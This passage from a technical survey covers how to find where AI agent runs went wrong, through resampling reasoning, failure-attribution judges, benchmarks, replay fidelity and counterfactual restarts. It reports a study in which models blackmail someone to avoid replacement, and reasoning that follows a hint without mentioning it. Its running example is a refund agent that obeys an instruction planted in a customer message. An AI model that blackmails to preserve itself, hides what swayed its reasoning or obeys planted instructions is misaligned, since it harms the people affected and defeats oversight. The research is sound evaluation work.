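Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when sentence Sᵢ stays, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. The measure D, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the shares are identical. Suppose the refund agent pays in 85 of 100 continuations that keep "the message authorizes an exception" and in 20 of 100 that replace it. Then

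D = 0.20 ln(0.20/0.85) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.15) ≈ 1.05

which is a large effect.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 reasoning texts, averaging 144 sentences, that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had more influence than those that recalled facts or calculated. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal first, which sharply raised the chance of the correct answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation.

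Two further methods, based on how later sentences draw on earlier ones inside the model, agreed only weakly with resampling (correlations of about 0.2). Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary. One difficulty is that a model may restate the deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes an important sentence look unimportant.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by resampling until the idea stopped coming back. They used a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and took 20 reasoning texts ending in blackmail from each of four models. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing those sentences took one to four attempts and barely changed the outcome, with a D of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, a D of 0.003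 is a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that laid out the blackmail plan had a larger effect.

So a label reading "blackmails to preserve itself" would rest on text that had almost no effect on the behavior. Macar and colleagues say this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the behavior. I am more cautious about that inference, since the threat of replacement stayed in the prompt and could have influenced the behavior without the sentence.

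The same study shows how an unmentioned hint can affect an answer. The researchers took reasoning that followed a hint without mentioning it and copied increasingly long portions into a prompt that had no hint. Across 40 questions, the share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often opens a correction, appeared 30 percent less often in hinted reasoning. This fits the thyroid results and means an investigator may find no single sentence where a hidden factor entered the reasoning.

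Editing the reasoning by hand is a poor substitute for resampling. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences to discourage blackmail, the sentences had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects.

Resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence text 100 times takes 14,400 continuations, so it makes sense to test only the few sentences a finding depends on. The investigator needs the raw reasoning and a model that will continue from a partial text. If the provider encrypts the reasoning, usually only the provider can run the test.

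### A rule for labeling reasons

When a tool shows a reason for an agent's choice, the label should name the source of that reason and include only claims the source supports. It should use the word "because" only after someone has changed the supposed reason and measured a difference in what the agent does.

| Evidence | Wording of the label |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text from before the action | "Before acting, the model wrote …", with the exact words |
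| Provider's summary | "The provider's summary mentions …" |
| Answer to a later question | "Asked afterwards, the agent answered …" |
| Another model's reading | "Model X classified this step as …", with the passage it relied on |
| No mention in the text | "The text does not mention …", never "the agent did not consider …" |
| Repeated restarts with the factor changed | "Without …, the agent did this in 5 of 100 restarts instead of 25" |

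Even the last row describes only how the agent tends to behave. Bürger and colleagues point out that such an experiment can't establish whether the factor influenced any individual response. The label for step 3 of the refund run could quote "the message authorizes an exception" and add that, in restarts from the same point, at least 80 percent of refunds depended on the planted instruction.

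## Finding the step where a run went wrong

In the refund example, the investigator already knew what to test and still needed 200 restarts to show that the planted instruction mattered. In a 50-step run where no step stands out, restarting the agent 200 times at every step would produce 10,000 continuations. Investigators therefore usually begin by reading the transcript and choosing a step that looks suspicious.

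### Ways to read a failed run

A person can read the run to find the mistake, but most published tools use a judge, a language model prompted to name the responsible step. The simplest judge reads the whole transcript at once and answers with a step number. A step-by-step judge is shown one more step at a time and names the first one it considers a mistake. With binary search, the judge picks which half of the run contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left, so a run of 64 steps takes six questions.

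A judge can also start from the visible effects of a mistake and work backwards. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* that this may be necessary because an agent's later steps build on its mistake and often look worse than the mistake itself. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes a browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the following steps trying and failing to recover. A judge that picks the worst-looking step will name one of those attempts rather than the wrong click.

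Their program, SOAP, gives each step i a score Sᵢ for how little it resembles ordinary steps inside a language model that reads the transcript. It then passes part of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ, where Bᵢ = Σ wᵢₜSₜ / Σ wᵢₜ over all later steps t

The weight wᵢₜ is the share of attention that the model gives to step i when it processes step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the suspicion scores of later steps add to those of earlier ones. Suppose that in the refund run the decision (step 3) scores 0.5, the payment (step 4) 0.8 and the confirmation (step 5) 0.2. When the model processes step 4, it gives 0.9 of its attention to step 3. When it processes step 5, it gives 0.3 to step 3 and 0.5 to step 4. With γ = 1, the payment's score rises to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and the decision's score rises to 0.5 + (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2)/1.2 = 1.15, so the decision now scores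 higher than the payment.

These weights come from a model reading the transcript, which may not be the model that ran the agent. They are a reasonable hint about which steps belong together, but they don't show that one step caused another.

### Step accuracy and agent accuracy

Researchers score a judge against labels, the steps that somebody has marked as responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the judge names the labeled step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it names belongs to the right agent, even if it is the wrong step.

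It is much easier to score well on agent accuracy than on step accuracy. The refund run has only one agent, so a judge that wrongly blamed the confirmation at step 5 would still be right about the agent. On long runs by teams of agents, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82 percent of the time but the right step only 36 percent.

Most labels are meant to mark the decisive step, but annotators usually choose it without correcting anything and re-running the agent. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) states that its annotators judge from the transcript and don't need to carry out an intervention. They also see suggestions from language models before they decide, which could bias the labels toward the answers such models tend to give.

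### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Who&When, the collection of failed runs mentioned earlier, started this line of work in 2025. Its best method named the right step in only about 14 percent of runs. The collection has one subset of short runs by automatically assembled teams, about 9 steps each, and one of much longer runs by a hand-built team. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, compared newer methods on both:

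| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% |
| AgenTracer | 37% | 21% |
| CHIEF | 40% | 24% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |

CHIEF has a language model turn the log into a graph of causes and then search the graph backwards. AgenTracer and ReCast are locators trained on many labeled failed runs. *AgenTracer* (2026) produced its labels by replaying runs with corrections and planting faults in runs, then used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

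ReCast feeds the transcript to Qwen3.5-27B, records the model's internal activity at each step, and computes how that activity differs from the average in successful runs. A small trained network then ranks the steps. Zheng and colleagues found a reason why this might work better than prompting a model for the answer. Probes applied to the internal activity of Qwen 7B located the labeled step in 48 percent of the short runs, while prompting the same model never located it in more than 14 percent.

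These scores may not require training. When Zheng and colleagues prompted current general models, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52 percent on short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39 percent on long ones. Judging by the percentages, they tested only 28 long runs, so each run changes the score by almost four points and the comparison with ReCast is rough.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) labels failed runs without human annotators. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one error, and lets the agent continue to a failure. The step with the injected error is the label. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, including tasks with images and video. On the text runs, GPT-5.6 Luna identified the right step 33 percent of the time when it was given the whole run at once and 64 percent when it went step by step. ReCast, trained on other runs from the same collection, reached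 91 percent.

Run length explains part of the gap between 91 percent here and 33 percent on Who&When's long runs. A random guess is right 26 percent of the time on Who&When Pro's text runs, so many of them must be short. A locator can also score well without understanding the run.

### Scoring well without reading

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared locators with a rule that always names the last step. Their agents handled simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The locator in this table uses the agent's internal activity:

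| Agent and task | Failed runs | Always the last step | Locator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 8B, shop | 110 | 96% | 12% |

The rule beat every learned locator tested, and a GPT-4o judge too, because of how the failures were labeled. Most were omissions, in which the agent stopped while the customer's goal was still within reach. No single step ruins the task in an omission, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is normally at the end.

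Naagarajan and Streif used replay to find out how many failures had a real decisive step. After each step of a failed run, they checked whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the desired state. In a larger collection of 596 failures, only 66 had a step that made this impossible. On 38 failures with a step confirmed in this way, the best position rule was right 44 percent of the time, against 42.5 percent for random guessing. Guessing did well because the runs were short, but position no longer gave any real advantage. Thirty-eight runs are too few to rank the locators.

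They recommend reporting a method's lift, which is its accuracy minus that of the best position rule:

L = Acc(method) − Acc(best position rule)

On Who&When's short runs, always naming the first step is right 15.9 percent of the time, while the published method RAFFLES scores 51.6 percent, a lift of almost 36 points. On the long runs, AgenTracer's lift of about 9 points could be due to chance, and the best result from the original 2025 paper is slightly worse than always naming the last step. The choice of rule also matters, because always naming the second step is right 26 percent of the time on the short runs, about as often as the best method in the original paper. ReCast scores well above all of these rules, so it does use some information from the runs' content.

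A method might score well on a benchmark without being able to work out what went wrong. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs in Who&When Pro from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. After the injected error in each run, the benchmark's pipeline had the agent continue without recording its reasoning. Picking the last step that contains reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-4.1, which read the runs.

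Xu and Gao then trained four judges on these labels, and all scored at least 99.7 percent. When they filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text, leaving the error where it was, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while judges without this training lost at most 9. The trained judges had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped, and a developer using them on a real failure would have had no warning of this.

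Injected errors can also be worded differently from natural ones. On smolagents, another system in Who&When Pro, a simple word-counting classifier found 95 percent of the errors using only the reasoning from one step at a time, without comparing it to the rest of the run. In AFTraj, a benchmark that includes both kinds of failure, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 at 50 percent overall. The classifier found 66 percent of injected errors but only 20 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of injected errors and 55 percent of natural ones.

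Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, so its 91 percent may not come from such traces. A team that wants to use a trained locator should still test it on naturally occurring failures from its own agents.

### Restarting the agent at the labeled step

The best way to check whether a step was correctly labelled as the mistake is to restart the agent from just before and just after it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 47 failed runs of a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers estimated the chance of success after many steps by running the agent repeatedly from each one. They then asked four judge models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) to name the first mistake.

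The judges gave 188 answers, 26 of which were "no mistake". The estimated chance of success did not fall at 66 percent of the steps they named. Only 7 answers named the step with the largest fall. The newest judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged at most one of the successful runs, but the estimated chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from the annotator's labels.

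In one run, the agent was repairing the plotting library matplotlib. At step 6, it ran a harmless-looking search that led it to the wrong part of the code. When the run was restarted from before that step, 9 of 32 attempts succeeded, but none of 32 did from after it. Across all the runs, only 6 percent of the largest drops in success rate came at a code edit, compared with 31 percent of the judges' labels. The judges tended to notice a wrong idea when the agent wrote it out or acted on it, often some steps after the agent had adopted it.

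The figure of 7 in 188 understates the judges' ability. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, so no single step stood out. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own measurement, it identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28 percent of the time.

The restarts also don't measure quite what the judges were looking for. They compare a step with what the same agent would usually have done at that point. Suppose the refund agent obeyed such messages 95 times in 100. Its chance of handling the case properly would be 5 percent before the decision at step 3 and close to zero after it, a fall too small for most experiments to detect. Correcting the decision would still have saved the money, so a label can be right under the usual definition even where the curve stays flat. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tasks that the agent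 solved in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts, but the agent may still nearly always make a particular mistake.

Even allowing for these reservations, a judge's answer was a poor guide to where these runs went wrong. The judges also disagreed with one another. The two most similar judges from different model generations, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave the same answer in 21 of 57 runs, including the successful ones. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed in 52, but they are so closely related that their agreement adds little confidence.

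### Why careful readers name different steps

People also disagree about where a run went wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, read 289 runs. They worked separately and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16 percent, two marked 28 percent, and only one marked 56 percent.

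In and colleagues attribute this to the experts' different ideas of how the task should have gone. If an agent writes code to answer a question, an expert who expected it to search the web first will mark that step, but one who thinks code is a reasonable start won't. This seems right, though there were only three experts, and when only one marked a step, the others may sometimes have just missed it.

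People agree much more on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* had people sort failures on a software benchmark into categories that separate the agent's faults from defects in the task. They reached a kappa of 0.93, which is close to perfect agreement. An investigator can therefore be fairly confident about whether the agent or the task caused a failure and still be unsure which step went wrong.

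Some of the disagreement comes from the question of which step went wrong. In an invented run, a customer wants to exchange a black lamp for a white one. At step 2, the agent misreads the stock list as showing that the white lamp is available. At step 6, it cancels the original order, which the shop cannot reinstate, and the last black lamp goes to someone else. At step 9, it discovers the problem and passes the customer to a person.

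| Question | Step | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the earliest mistake? | 2 | Making the agent read stock lists correctly |
| Where was the last chance to recover? | 6 | Deciding which action needs a check or an approval |
| Where did the agent give up? | 9 | Improving how it handles problems and hands over cases |

All three answers are correct. If the agent had stopped instead of canceling the order, recovery would have been possible after every step, and any label in the second row would be made up.

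Judges often look for a different step from the one a benchmark labels, and the mismatch goes unnoticed. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline runs, judges looked for an early cause, while the labels marked the step where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif told one judge, Mistral-Small-24B, about this convention, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent on one set of runs and from 5 to 31 percent on another. Much of its earlier error came from misunderstanding which step to look for, rather than from reading the runs poorly.

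### Using a judge's answer

The prompt should therefore state which of these steps the judge is to find and ask for several candidates, each with the passage that makes it suspicious. Running a judge several times and counting how often it named each step gave In and colleagues better rankings, and combining models from different companies improved them further. A ranked list includes the labeled step more often than a single answer does. On one part of TraceElephant, ReCast's first choice was the labeled step 36 percent of the time, and its first five choices included it 78 percent of the time. Many of those runs have only about ten steps, though, so five guesses cover much of a run.

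Before relying on a judge, a team can label a few dozen of its own natural failures and compare the judge with the best rule that picks a step by position alone. The team should also include successful runs, because a judge that reports a decisive mistake in most of those will also report one in a failed run, whether or not the run contains one.

Someone who can restart the agent then tests the candidates. They are worth testing first because this takes little work, but it may not shorten the search by much. Shen and colleagues simulated a search that began with GPT-6.1 Sol's answer and stopped if the chance of success fell sharply there. The search stopped there in 40 of 940 simulations, and the average number of continuations fell only from 276 to 255. If the restarts show no change at any candidate, the investigator should test the rest of the run, starting with the steps in which the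 agent was only reading.

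## Restoring an earlier point in a run and continuing from it

A restart from just before step 3 is evidence about the original refund run only if the agent is back in the situation it faced then. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, divide that situation into three parts. For the refund run, they might look like this:

| Part | Just before step 3 | If the restored version is wrong |
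|---|---|---|
| Environment state | The shop's database, with the order and no refund | The agent may find that the shop has already paid |
| Process state | Open connections, login sessions and the positions of random-number generators in the running programs | A tool call may fail that originally worked |
| History | The instructions, the customer's message and the order record | The agent decides from different information |

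The history is the easiest part to restore for anyone who stored the exact prompts. The other two take more work, and mistakes in them are harder to notice.

### Snapshots, re-execution and stored results

Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux note in *Execution replay and debugging* that record-and-replay debuggers work only if the second run receives the same inputs and operating system responses as the first.

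One such debugger is rr, which O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues built partly at Mozilla and described in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017). It records the operating system's responses to the program and the order in which parts of the program took turns, then reproduces both during replay. According to *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019), rr produces large logs, and it slows down highly parallel programs because it runs their threads one at a time.

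A debugger of this kind repeats the whole run. Someone studying an agent wants to repeat it only up to a chosen step and then let the model decide afresh. There are three main ways to get to that step:

| Method | Work needed for each restart | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Load a snapshot | From about 2 milliseconds to several seconds | Anything outside the snapshot, such as remote services |
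| Re-execute the recorded actions | Grows with the number of steps | Nothing in principle, but chance, time or a changed service can alter the results |
| Feed back stored results | No model or tool calls before the chosen step | Changes that the tools made to the environment |

Some snapshots save only files, not the memory of running programs. If a tool restores only the files, a program that is still running may rely on file contents that no longer exist.

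*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's commands, that saves files and memory together. In tests on agents that search for code repairs and often backtrack, saving a point took 10.83 milliseconds on average, and returning to one took 1.86 milliseconds. Two other sandboxes, which save a whole virtual machine, took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds to return to a saved point. Copying the files back and repeating the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent on the actions and most of the rest on restarting the agent.

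DeltaBox is fast because only about 12 percent of the memory and 0.005 percent of the files change between steps. It saves the files by freezing the current layer of changes and putting an empty layer on top. It saves the memory by keeping a frozen copy of the agent's process, from which it can quickly start another. 100 restarts add about a fifth of a second, compared with 24 minutes for copying and repeating. The model's response time then becomes the main source of delay.

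Connections to the model provider are harder to copy, because the provider's end doesn't return to its earlier state. DeltaBox keeps them in a separate process that it never rolls back. It also doesn't restore the operating system's kernel, so the system clock and any random numbers programs request from the kernel will differ after a restart.

Even a complete snapshot helps only if somebody took it during the original run, and restoring it can fail without warning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, the program kept using the databases it had in memory and showed no error message. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

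Without a snapshot, an investigator can rerun the agents from the beginning and feed them stored results. SymTrace, a tool described in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), does this by intercepting every request the agents make to a model or tool. Before the chosen step, it returns the recorded result if the request matches the recorded one and stops the replay if it doesn't. From that step on, it sends requests to the real model and tools.

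Luan and colleagues used SymTrace to replay 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems, with three attempts each. The same failure recurred in 81 percent of the replays, compared with 68 percent of complete re-runs. Most failures came so early that SymTrace had only two or three recorded events to feed back, and in those cases its advantage was about 10 percentage points. The advantage was about 26 points when there were nine or more events. The figures are approximate because a language model judged whether two failures were the same, but a check of 72 judgments found only five clear mistakes.

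Feeding back results would work well for a restart before step 3 of the refund run, because steps 1 and 2 only read information. For a restart before step 5, the agent's history would say the payment went through, but the database would have no refund. The investigator would first have to add the refund to a copy of the database.

### Why an unchanged re-run can differ

The simplest reason is sampling. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely word, doesn't fully solve this for hosted models. Shah explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions slightly affects the result. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two words are almost equally likely, this difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may change too. Shah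 found that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed (the number that starts a random-number generator).

Pakhomov and Nijkamp saw a similar contrast at temperature 1. They re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four comparable responses matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 responses matched. Four responses is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

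Matching seeds may not be enough to reproduce a run on one's own hardware either. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulation that a connection error interrupted. The researchers re-ran it with the same seeds, but the new run differed from the part that had already finished. They rightly replaced the whole run instead of attaching the new ending to the old beginning, since the new ending followed from a different one.

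The provider may also have updated the model behind an alias or withdrawn the old version, in which case none of the three methods can restore it.

Live services change too. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one for exceeding its rate limit. The passage of time can also change the result. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, an order that qualified during the original run may no longer qualify in a replay two months later. In Gaia2's simulated smartphone, a message can arrive before a step it originally followed if the model replies more slowly. Froger and colleagues deal with outages and rate limits by pausing the simulated clock while the model responds, then moving it forward by a matching amount.

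The combined effect can be large even at temperature 0. Luan and colleagues re-ran 54 successful runs three times each with the same configuration, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

### Payments, e-mails and mock tools

If an investigator restarted the refund agent 100 times just before step 4 with the real payment tool, the shop could pay up to 100 more refunds. Restoring the shop's own database afterwards would not recover the money. Dong and colleagues note that undoing changes on a remote service needs that service's cooperation, for example through transactions it can cancel or a second action that compensates for the first. The shop might reverse a payment this way, but the customer would still have received the confirmation.

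The usual solution is a mock tool, which accepts the same requests as the real one but has no outside effect. Shah used mock tools and left real tools with side effects out of scope. A mock refund tool could store the agent's request and return a receipt in the usual format, which is enough to find out whether the agent tries to issue the refund.

Stored tool responses may not be enough once the agent continues from the restored point. If the agent issues a simulated refund and then looks up the order again, the mock database has to show the refund. The agent may also request something it never requested in the original run, such as the customer's earlier purchases, for which there is no stored response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit rule for such requests, and for resetting the simulated state between attempts when tools can change it.

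A sensible rule is to answer read-only requests from a copy of the database and stop the continuation at any other request that the mock can't handle. The investigator should report how many continuations stopped. Leaving out the stopped continuations would bias the result, because an agent that behaves differently from the original is more likely to make a request the mock can't handle.

Gaia2 avoids many of these problems by simulating every app. The apps keep their data inside the simulation, so an e-mail reaches only a simulated inbox. The environment behaves the same way each time it runs from the same starting state and seed. But to study an incident in a real shop this way, somebody has to build a simulation of that shop, and the simulation may omit the detail that caused the failure.

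### Identical copies that differed from the original run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed in November 2026 why making several copies and seeing whether they behave alike isn't enough to check a restoration. They used AgentCE-Bench, a collection of tasks in which an agent uses tools to fill in missing entries. The benchmark can make tool calls fail at random, at a rate the researcher sets.

They replaced the language model with a fixed rule that knew the correct answers and retried failed calls up to ten times. With the model removed, any difference had to come from the environment or the restoration. They chose 24 points to restore, covering six kinds of task, each with few or many entries to fill in and a restart one third or two thirds of the way through.

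Their program saved each point, restored it five times, and compared the copies by computing a hash of each one. The hashes were identical. With random tool failures switched off, the copies had passed this test at every point tried.

Next, they switched on the failures, at 5 percent of calls in one condition and 20 percent in the other. They let the original run continue as a reference and started each restored copy in a new process with the same seed as the original. At all 24 points, the five copies behaved identically, but they differed from the original run at 9 points with the 5 percent failure rate and at 20 points with the 20 percent rate.

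The reason was the random-number generator. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and each tool call uses up the next one. The snapshot did not include how far the original run had got in that sequence. Suppose that a call fails if its number is below 0.20, and that the original run had used three numbers when the researchers saved it:

| Position in the sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
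| Number | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Original run | before the snapshot | before the snapshot | before the snapshot | works | fails | works |
| Every restored copy | works | works | fails | works | fails | works |

In the original run, the second call after the snapshot fails. In every restored copy, the second call works and the third fails, because the copies all start from the same wrong position.

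Pakhomov and Nijkamp then saved the generator's position with the snapshot and restored it before each continuation. The differences disappeared at all 24 points and at both failure rates. Rebuilding each point by repeating the recorded actions with the original seed also matched the original run every time, because the repeated actions drew the same numbers from the generator.

The final grade did not differ in any condition. The fixed rule kept retrying until its calls succeeded, so it completed the task even when the failures came at different moments. Comparing only the grades would therefore have missed the flaws in the original snapshots.

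This experiment had no language model, so it doesn't show how much a misplaced tool failure would affect a real agent. The 24 points came from one benchmark, and the counts depend on the setup. When every run used the same fixed seed, the copies differed from the original at 18 and 24 points. Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the version with a separate seed for each point as their main result only after seeing both. But in both versions the copies agreed with one another and differed from the original, so this choice doesn't affect the main lesson.

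### Measuring replay fidelity

The experiment implies a simple control: before changing anything, restore the point, let the run continue unedited, and compare it with the original. The share of attempts that match is the replay fidelity:

F = (number of restored runs that match the original) / (number of attempted restorations)

The denominator for fidelity should include attempts that crash. With those attempts included, the first snapshots had a fidelity of 15/24 (63 percent) at the lower failure rate and 4/24 (17 percent) at the higher one.

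When the agent uses a language model, the comparison must have two parts. The investigator first repeats the original run's recorded actions from the restored point, without calling the model, and checks whether the tools return the recorded results. This tests the environment and process state. Actions that are unsafe to repeat need mock tools, so this check can't test the real versions of those tools.

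The second part tests the model. Shah proposes reporting an action-match rate, the share of cases in which the model chooses the recorded action again. This rate can be low even when the restoration is perfect. If the refund agent pays in only 25 percent of restarts from before step 3, a perfect restoration will reproduce the recorded decision only a quarter of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing restored and live runs on a chosen measure and fixing the largest acceptable difference in advance. After an incident, an investigator usually can't produce more live continuations, so the best substitute is to rebuild the point in a second way, such as by re-executing the recorded actions, and compare the two sets of results.

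The result also depends on what has to match. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs without calling a model. They tried two settings. One set the random seed once at the start, and the other reset it before every interaction. The table shows how many runs matched the original in both of two attempts:

| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset each time |
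|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

With the seed set once, fidelity is 59, 93 or 99 percent, depending on the row. Most of the gap between the first two rows came from printed expiry times for login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in. A fixed program ignores these times, but a live agent could react to them, so it is safer to count them as differences when a model will continue the run.

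Even the strictest comparison missed a difference in login tokens. In one run with 20 logins, both settings passed every check, although the first had produced 20 different tokens and the second had produced the same token each time. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then used the first token to change a playlist. The change went through when the tokens were different, but the service refused it when they were identical, because logging out had canceled the only token. The service kept its list of canceled tokens in memory, not in the database.

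A restored point can be good enough for one continuation but not for another, so a report should state the fidelity, what the investigator compared, and which kinds of later action the restoration has to support. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed earlier methods, including CausalFlow, Who&When Pro and the re-runs in TraceElephant, and found no fidelity measurements of the kind they recommend. Those restorations may well have been accurate, but readers can't tell how accurate.

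### Editing a message and continuing

Developers often need less precision than this because they want to try out ideas. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that send one another messages. It saves every agent's state before each message. A user can go back to a message, edit it or leave it unchanged, and let the agents continue from there. The new attempt appears in a column beside the old one, so the user can see where the two attempts diverge.

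Each agent needs functions to save and load its state, and its developer decides what state to include. For the web-browsing agent, AGDebugger saves the page's address and scroll position, but not the state of the page's scripts or the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" policy. It is reasonable for trying out a repair, since the agent can look at the page again before it acts, but the saved state is too incomplete to support a claim about why the original run failed.

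Fourteen people who had experience with language models tried AGDebugger. Six of them looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked resets and the overview of attempts. They described the errors equally well with both, though five preferred the full version. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they began to edit, so they still had to find a promising step before restarting the agents.

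The other eight received a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer, such as the number of at-bats a baseball player had in 1977. They made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading it. They rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but only two of them got the agents to the right answer. Both had edited messages near the beginning of the run, though two successes are too few to show that early edits work better.

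Several participants couldn't tell whether an edit had made any difference. The agents sometimes seemed to ignore it, and its effect could take several messages to appear. Even when the outcome changed, the cause could have been chance. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. The developer also needs to continue the run several times without the edit, for comparison.

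## Measuring what a different choice would have changed

AGDebugger's users needed two sets of re-runs, one with their edit and one without it. The effect of the edit is the difference between them:

effect = E[y | restart with the change] − E[y | restart without the change]

Here y is the outcome score, and E is its average over all the ways the agent might continue. If y can only be 0 or 1, the average is the chance of success, which an investigator estimates from the share of continuations that succeed. If the score allows partial credit, it also helps to compare the full spread of scores, because an edit can replace half-finished jobs with a mix of perfect results and complete failures and leave the average unchanged.

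A placebo re-run restarts the agent without the change, keeping its original action and running everything after it again. Subtracting the placebo success rate from the success rate with the change removes the successes the agent would have had anyway on a second try.

Suppose the investigator restarts the refund agent 100 times with the original decision at step 3, and the agent avoids the refund in 2 runs. In another 100 runs, the agent decides again at step 3 and avoids the refund in 75. Deciding again raises the rate of avoiding the refund by 73 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 64 to 82.

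### Five ways to intervene

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, has five interventions. This table applies them to the refund run with invented numbers:

| Intervention | Example | Successes in 100 | Placebo successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The agent makes the decision at step 3 again | 75 | 2 |
| Force an action | At step 3, the agent passes the case to a person | 99 | 2 |
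| Change a result | The message at step 1 arrives without the planted instruction | 95 | 75 |
| Edit the history | Before step 4, the note reads "refund under review" | 60 | 2 |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from step 3 | 90 | 75 |

The placebo differs between rows because each comparison should change only one thing. Removing the planted instruction also makes the agent decide again, so the investigator compares it with restarts in which the agent decides again with the instruction still in place. Comparing 95 with 2 would count the benefit of a second try as part of the instruction's effect.

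Redrawing an action from the same agent shows whether the recorded action was worse than what the agent usually does. Forcing a better action can also expose a mistake that the agent nearly always makes, which redrawing would rarely reveal. *AgenTracer* forces corrected actions in its replays.

Shah's measurements come only from small artificial models with a cause built in. In one three-step model, the middle step decided the outcome, and redrawing correctly identified that step as the cause. This is a sensible first test of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents.

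### Editing the agent's history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of history edit. The results in the table come from studies they review:

| Edit | In the refund run | A result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors in the history | Change the note to "does not qualify" | Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited code from earlier repairs |
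| Attribute the same words to another source | Present the planted instruction as a tool's output | Models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 points more often when it no longer appeared as their own thought |
| Substitute a synthetic history of equal length | Replace earlier messages with harmless text | One model's rate of cooperation in a repeated game rose from 6.9% to 97.4% |
| Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary | Add an old version of the refund rules | After a new summary, a measure of the burden on agents was higher by 0.131 after one action and by 0.509 after five |

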